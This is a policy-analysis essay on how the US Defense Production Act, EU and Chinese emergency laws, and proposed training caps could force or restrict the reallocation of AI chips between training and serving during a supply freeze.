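If the supply of new chips stopped, a government could order companies to put a training run ahead of their customers. It could also take over data centers, or restrict training and so push chips toward other uses. Most of the powers it would need date from wars and shortages of physical goods. Lawyers began applying them to AI in earnest in 2026, but in a dispute over how the military may use an existing model. Nobody wrote these laws for a fixed chip stock, so how they would apply to one has to be inferred from the legal texts and past cases.

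### Putting a training run ahead of customers

The main American law for directing private industry is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Its Title I, set out in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the president two powers. The priority power lets the president make companies perform defense contracts before any others. The allocation power lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" as needed for the national defense. Congress has gradually widened the meaning of national defense to include natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

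The Department of Commerce runs the priority system for most industries under the rules in *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, published in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. If the Pentagon wanted a large model trained quickly, the Secretary of Defense would first have to determine in writing that the project was necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Pentagon could then sign a contract with a developer and mark it with a priority rating, making it a rated order. The contract would need a specific delivery date, because "as soon as possible" doesn't qualify under the rules.

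The developer would have to accept the order unless an exception applied, and having already promised the chips to ordinary customers isn't one. It would also have to place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's suppliers include the cloud companies that rent them most of their chips. Those companies would have to put the run ahead of tenants without rated orders and pass the rating on to anyone who sold them switches or cables for it.

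Orders can be rated DX or DO. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated ones, but only as far as necessary to meet the delivery date. The date therefore determines how many chips a rated training run takes from other work. At 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 390,000 H100e to finish in 100 days, and half as many to finish in 200.

A rated order also lets the company decide where to find the capacity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have supplied those 390,000 H100e from its research chips alone. A government that wanted the company to use serving chips for the run would have to order a larger run, set an earlier date, or use the allocation power.

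### Whether the rules reach cloud computing

The definitions in the priority rules are broad enough to cover cloud computing, though they don't name it. The rules define services to include any effort needed to develop, produce or use an industrial resource. They define facilities to include nearly every kind of building except farms, churches and private homes, along with "services relating to the use of" the building. A data center is a building, and renting out the chips inside is a service that relates to its use. The rules exclude some communications services, which fall under a separate executive order, but renting chips for a training run would be hard to classify as one.

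Agency practice also supports this conclusion. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that agencies regularly use priority ratings to buy software and IT services, and he describes this part of the Act as well established (Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

The government would probably have a stronger legal case for ordering computing capacity than for ordering a finished model. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a company may reject a rated order for something it doesn't normally supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms. Cloud companies routinely rent out large clusters, but a developer that had never trained a frontier model to a government's specifications could argue that doing so would be a new service. The Pentagon could avoid that argument by renting the chips under a rated order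 and then finding a developer willing to use them.

### Moving chips from one use to another

Allocation orders come much closer to forced diversion. eCFR's *Allocation Actions* describes three types. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet. A directive requires it to take or stop particular actions and can make it "divert the use of materials, services, or facilities from one purpose to another". An allotment limits how much of something a company may use for a given purpose.

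The government could therefore use a directive to order a cloud company to move a cluster from serving to training. The same wording would also let it move chips out of training, and an allotment could cap how many chips a developer used for training. In either case, the government would have to show that the order promoted the national defense.

Commerce can use allocation orders only when priority ratings can't meet defense needs, or when using ratings would seriously disrupt the economy for a long time. It first has to write a plan that lists the facilities involved, gives start and end dates, and evaluates the effect on civilian markets. It can't ration goods or services at the retail level, so it presumably couldn't set limits for individual ChatGPT subscribers.

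Commerce must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers, and it may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Both requirements are hard to meet in pretraining. If the government wanted a million H100e for one run, and the five leading developers contributed in proportion to their fleets at the end of 2025, each would give up about 16%. The run would have to use several types of chips scattered across many sites. That would work for generating reinforcement-learning attempts, but conventional pretraining needs chips on one fast network. SpaceX's two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, enough for the whole run, but SpaceX and its tenants would bear nearly all the loss. Commerce might try to even this out by ordering other companies to take on the displaced customers.

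Another safeguard may not protect AI customers. Under the U.S. Code, the president can't use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that it is scarce, essential to defense and impossible to obtain otherwise without hardship. But this limit applies only to "any material", while the allocation power also covers services and facilities. Because computing time is a service, a government that redirected it without moving the chips, which are materials, could argue that it didn't need the finding.

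In a real shortage, a president could easily make the required finding. On March 18, 2020, five days after declaring a national emergency over Covid-19, President Trump issued an order finding that ventilators and protective equipment met the test. The order let the health secretary control how companies distributed them.

### Taking over data centers

The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized the seizure. A president who took over a data center today without a law that clearly allowed it would face the same objection.

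One older power of seizure is still in force. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill them. The section covers "articles or materials", so the government would struggle to apply it to computing time.

Seizing a data center would also give the government little that it couldn't get from a directive. The data center would still need its engineers, and a frontier training run would need researchers who know the training methods. The government couldn't use Title I to make these people work for it, because neither the priority power nor the mandatory-acceptance rule applies to employment contracts.

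### The Act's expiry date

The priority and allocation powers expire unless Congress keeps renewing them. Congress last extended the Act in a stopgap spending law, which moved its expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The law passed 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trapnell's (2026) *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* reports that Congress had not agreed on another stopgap by the end of November. Senator Mike Rounds expected one that would run until February or March. It would also have to extend the Act for the powers to continue.

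If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government could not issue new priority or allocation orders under Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that would remain in force, and the section containing those powers isn't one of them. The Act has lapsed at least twice in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The earlier lapse coincided with the Gulf War, and in January 1991 the president gave Commerce similar priority powers under the Selective Service Act. That substitute might not work for computing time, which isn't an article or a material. In a crisis over Taiwan, Congress could renew the Act within days, but until then the president would have much less to threaten companies with.

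A longer renewal may come with conditions. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would extend most of the powers to 2031. As the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains, the bill would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would rule out an order to help an American developer win an ordinary commercial race, but it would do little to prevent an order after a halt in chip supplies from Taiwan, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

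The government has lately used the Act more to pay companies than to give them orders. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline, up to $425 million for upgrading coal plants and up to $50 million for power lines. That money comes from a different part of the Act, which finances new production. Such funding would help little when factories can't make more chips, though the government could also rent existing chips with ordinary defense spending.

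### The threat to Anthropic

The US government has applied the Defense Production Act to AI before. In 2023, President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to require developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights. The requirement did not restrict how companies used their chips, and President Trump later rescinded the order that imposed it.

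In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to go much further after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a Friday deadline to back down. If it didn't, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Act to make it adapt Claude to military needs. The Pentagon chose the supply-chain designation, so no court had to decide whether the Act could compel an AI developer in this way.

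The dispute was about the terms on which Anthropic supplied a model and did not involve chips, but the legal questions Rozenshtein raises also apply to a forced training run. The main one is whether the government can demand something a company doesn't already sell. In his view, an order to give the military faster access to Claude would clearly be lawful. An order to drop Anthropic's usage restrictions is a closer case, although the breadth of the allocation power favors the government. An order to retrain Claude would be the hardest to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product.

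By that reasoning, an order to rent out chips carries little legal risk, while an order to train a particular model carries a lot. Courts have also become wary of agencies that claim sweeping powers from vague laws. An order to divert a facility would be less vulnerable to that objection than forced retraining, since Congress expressly gave the president power to allocate facilities. But judges have had few chances to set limits on that power. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have hardly used it since the Korean War.

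A developer could also argue that training a model involves choices about what it should express, and that the First Amendment bars the government from dictating those choices. The law on this is unsettled. The argument would be much weaker for a cloud company that only supplied the chips.

Rozenshtein expects that a company would obey a formal order under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order within days. A suspension in the first week would return the chips to customers before the training run had produced anything useful. If the court refused, a 100-day run could finish before the judge reached a final decision.

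The government may be able to force reallocation with a credible threat, without winning in court or even issuing an order. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth's threat could have worked this way. In a shortage, a government could do the same, and companies that depend on it for contracts, export licenses and power connections would have reason to agree. Using the Act this way could also lose the government some support in Congress. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning it against American companies would end bipartisan support for a strong Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

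### Who would bear the cost

A cloud company would lose little from a rated order, because the government would pay the company's normal rent. The company is not allowed to charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, but if the shortage had already raised rents, the government would pay the higher rent too.

A developer that had to give up serving chips could lose much more. By the earlier estimate, moving 30% of Anthropic's serving chips for 100 days would use about $1.1 billion of chip time and lose up to $5.5 billion in sales. If the government paid only for the chip time, Anthropic would be as much as $4.4 billion short. It might recover more by negotiating a higher price for the finished model, since there would be no comparable price because ordinary customers don't buy custom frontier models.

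The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but customers who lost service would have a weak claim. The Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy steel at a good price when the government took the steelmaker's whole output during the First World War. In 1923, the Supreme Court denied Omnia compensation because the government had taken the steel and only frustrated Omnia's contract. A hospital or software company that lost its AI service could expect a similar ruling.

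The customers probably couldn't sue the developer either, because the Act protects companies from damages for complying with an order. This would override the service promises that normally keep chips on inference. A developer that already wanted to put training first might therefore welcome a rated order, because it could then drop customers without breaking its contracts.

The government could also rent the chips without compelling anyone. A million H100e for 100 days would cost $4.8 billion at $2 an hour. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for the Act's programs in its 2027 budget, mostly for things like missiles, minerals and chemicals. Rents would be higher in a freeze, but even at five times that price, the total would be less than the Pentagon's request. Compulsion would be most useful where chips were tied up in long leases and their users wouldn't sell at any reasonable price.

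### Europe and China

The European Union has its own priority-rated orders under its 2023 Chips Act. If the member states declare a semiconductor crisis, the European Commission can require certain chip factories to accept orders for crisis-relevant products and fill them first. These are factories that received a special status under the Act or agreed to the obligation in return for public money. The orders must serve critical sectors such as health, energy and defense.

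These orders cover semiconductors and the materials for making them. The Commission couldn't use them to reassign a chip already installed in a data center, because that chip has left the factory. Europe's factories also make few if any AI accelerators, so priority over their output would do little to replace chips from Taiwan. A European government that wanted to redirect installed chips would have to rely on its national emergency laws and could reach only data centers on its own territory.

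China has more direct means of forcing a reallocation. Its National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency, with compensation. The state also owns the large telecom companies, which operate many of the country's data centers, and since 2022 it has steered new data centers toward eight regional hubs. It can often instruct a computing center as its owner or funder, without using emergency powers.

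Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese regulators had ordered state-funded data centers less than 30% complete to remove installed foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. This is some evidence that the state can override a data center's choice of hardware, even after installation. But the order was meant to promote Chinese chips rather than to divert computing power to training, and it applied to centers still under construction. Moving a working cluster away from paying customers would be a larger step. China could probably do this faster than the United States could, with less risk of a court stopping it, but many of its data centers are small or use incompatible chips, which would make one large pretraining run difficult.

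### Computers that governments already control

Governments could reallocate public supercomputers without compulsory orders, but these machines are small by the standards of frontier training. JUPITER, the largest in Europe, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, it could complete a training run of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of the compute used to train Grok 4. During that time, Europe's scientists could not use it for climate models and other research.

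The US Department of Energy announced a larger system called Solstice in October 2025, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each counts as about 2.5 H100e, a 100-day run on all of them would reach 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train Grok 4. A government with a system that size could complete one large run without affecting commercial customers. To go much beyond that, it would need the private fleets. Systems still waiting for their chips when a freeze began might never be finished.

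### What earlier reallocations achieved

In the Second World War, the US government at first relied on priority ratings to direct metals to military production. Agencies issued so many high ratings that their holders had claims to more metal than existed, and a rating no longer guaranteed delivery. The War Production Board replaced this system with the Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942 and fully in place by mid-1943. Each quarter, the board allotted the available steel, copper and aluminum to the Army, the Navy and other claimants, which then divided their shares among their contractors.

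The plan kept claims in line with supply, and military production rose. American factories built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944, up from about 19,000 in 1941. But much of the increase came from new factories and aluminum plants. With a fixed chip stock, a government could only divide the existing chips.

The same thing could happen to ratings for chips. All DO orders rank equally, so a training run with a DO rating would not go ahead of the military's own AI services if those had DO ratings too. As more agencies rated their orders, each rating would do less to move an order ahead, and the government would have to fall back on allocation, as it did in 1942.

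The wartime car industry is perhaps a closer comparison, since the government ended civilian production in February 1942 and the factories switched to military goods. Drivers could keep using the cars they already owned, but AI customers would lose their service as soon as the chips stopped running it. Diverting the chips would therefore do immediate political damage.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used rated orders to get medical goods faster. General Motors, which had never made ventilators in quantity, worked with the manufacturer Ventec to deliver 30,000 of them under a rated contract by the start of September 2020. By then, hospitals needed fewer than doctors had feared in March, and many of the machines went into the national stockpile. Ratings also gave vaccine makers first claim on scarce supplies and factory time. The ratings helped, but so did billions of dollars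 in advance purchases, and the effects are hard to separate.

Covid-19 vaccine production also displaced other customers. Catalent, which fills vials for drugmakers, had to make room for the vaccines under rated orders. Horizon Therapeutics, another client, ran out of Tepezza, a treatment for thyroid eye disease, in December 2020, and patients could not get normal supplies until the following spring. The shortage lasted about as long as a 100-day training run, and the government accepted it because the vaccines were so valuable. But it involved one drug for an uncommon disease, while a large diversion of serving chips would affect millions of people at once.

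### Whether a government would want to

A halt in Taiwan's chip production would strengthen the case for forcing companies to reallocate chips. If war or a blockade caused the halt, the United States would already be in a military crisis, and it could no longer maintain its AI lead over China by buying more chips. Officials who believed that the next model would decide that competition might treat a training run as a weapons program. A visible shortage would also help them justify intervening, since rising prices and companies turning customers away would mean that chips were already being rationed, and the government would only be changing how.

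Yet the government is a large user of the models it would be taking chips from. Axios reported that the American military used Claude in its raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In a crisis, commanders would want more access to existing models immediately, while a new model would take months. The priority power would suit that need because it could move the military to the front of the queue. Civilian agencies, hospitals and software companies would also ask for protection, and critical infrastructure already counts as national defense under the Act.

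Hospitals and the military probably account for a small part of all serving, so a directive could exempt them and still divert chips from entertainment or free chatbots. But many essential services reach AI through other companies' software, so a cloud company may not know which requests come from a hospital. This would make it difficult for Commerce to write the required evaluation of civilian effects, and mistakes could be dangerous.

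A government would also have less need to intervene if developers were already moving chips into training on their own, as they might if they expected AI research to speed up progress. An order would change the outcome most when a firm wanted to keep serving its customers, or when no single company had enough well-connected chips for the run. In the first months of a freeze, rated orders for the government's own use of AI seem much more likely than a forced training run. An order for a large cluster becomes plausible in a long war, and the government would have its best legal chance if it asked for capacity and paid the market rent.

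### Pressure to restrict training

The strongest political pressure in late 2026 was in the opposite direction. Bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models or limit how fast capabilities grow, though none had become law by early December. Their effect on chips would depend on whether they restricted training or release. A law that allowed training but delayed a model's release would let developers keep their research chips but postpone sales from the new model. A limit on training would free chips for other work.

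The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, has proposed an especially strict version. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes MIRI's plan for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, which would cover large reinforcement-learning runs.

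At 30% utilisation, 100,000 H100e would reach the 10²⁴ limit in a little over nine hours. The agreement would therefore end frontier training as developers now practice it, along with most of their larger trials. The number of chips released would depend on how much other research continued. If OpenAI had stopped only its final runs, and these took a tenth of its research computing, it could have added about 87,000 H100e to serving at the end of 2025, an increase of 10%. If it had stopped all research, its serving capacity would have doubled.

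Developers might then use the extra capacity to make existing models reason for longer. Ruiloba Portilla tested how well this makes up for less training by comparing models on several benchmarks. Offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute took roughly 25 times as much inference. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match models that had ten times the training and used 111,000 tokens. That is only a 14-fold difference, so the 25-fold estimate is rough. Longer reasoning also stopped helping beyond a certain point, and models with more training did better at any given number of tokens.

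Even if the serving fleet doubled, few customers could have that much extra reasoning. The fleet could give about 4% of requests 25 times as much computing, or about 8% of requests 14 times as much, if the rest stayed the same. A limit on training would relieve the shortage for ordinary users, but it would not give most of them the equivalent of a better model.

Some of the chips might also return to training by generating synthetic data, which Ruiloba Portilla finds has become cheaper as inference costs have fallen. Public data don't show whether developers are already using such data to make repeated improvements. A government that wanted the freed chips to serve customers would have to count this synthetic data toward the limit, as the European Commission's guidelines do, or tell companies directly how to use the chips. The American allocation power might allow such an order, but the government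 would have to argue that keeping AI services running was a matter of national defense.
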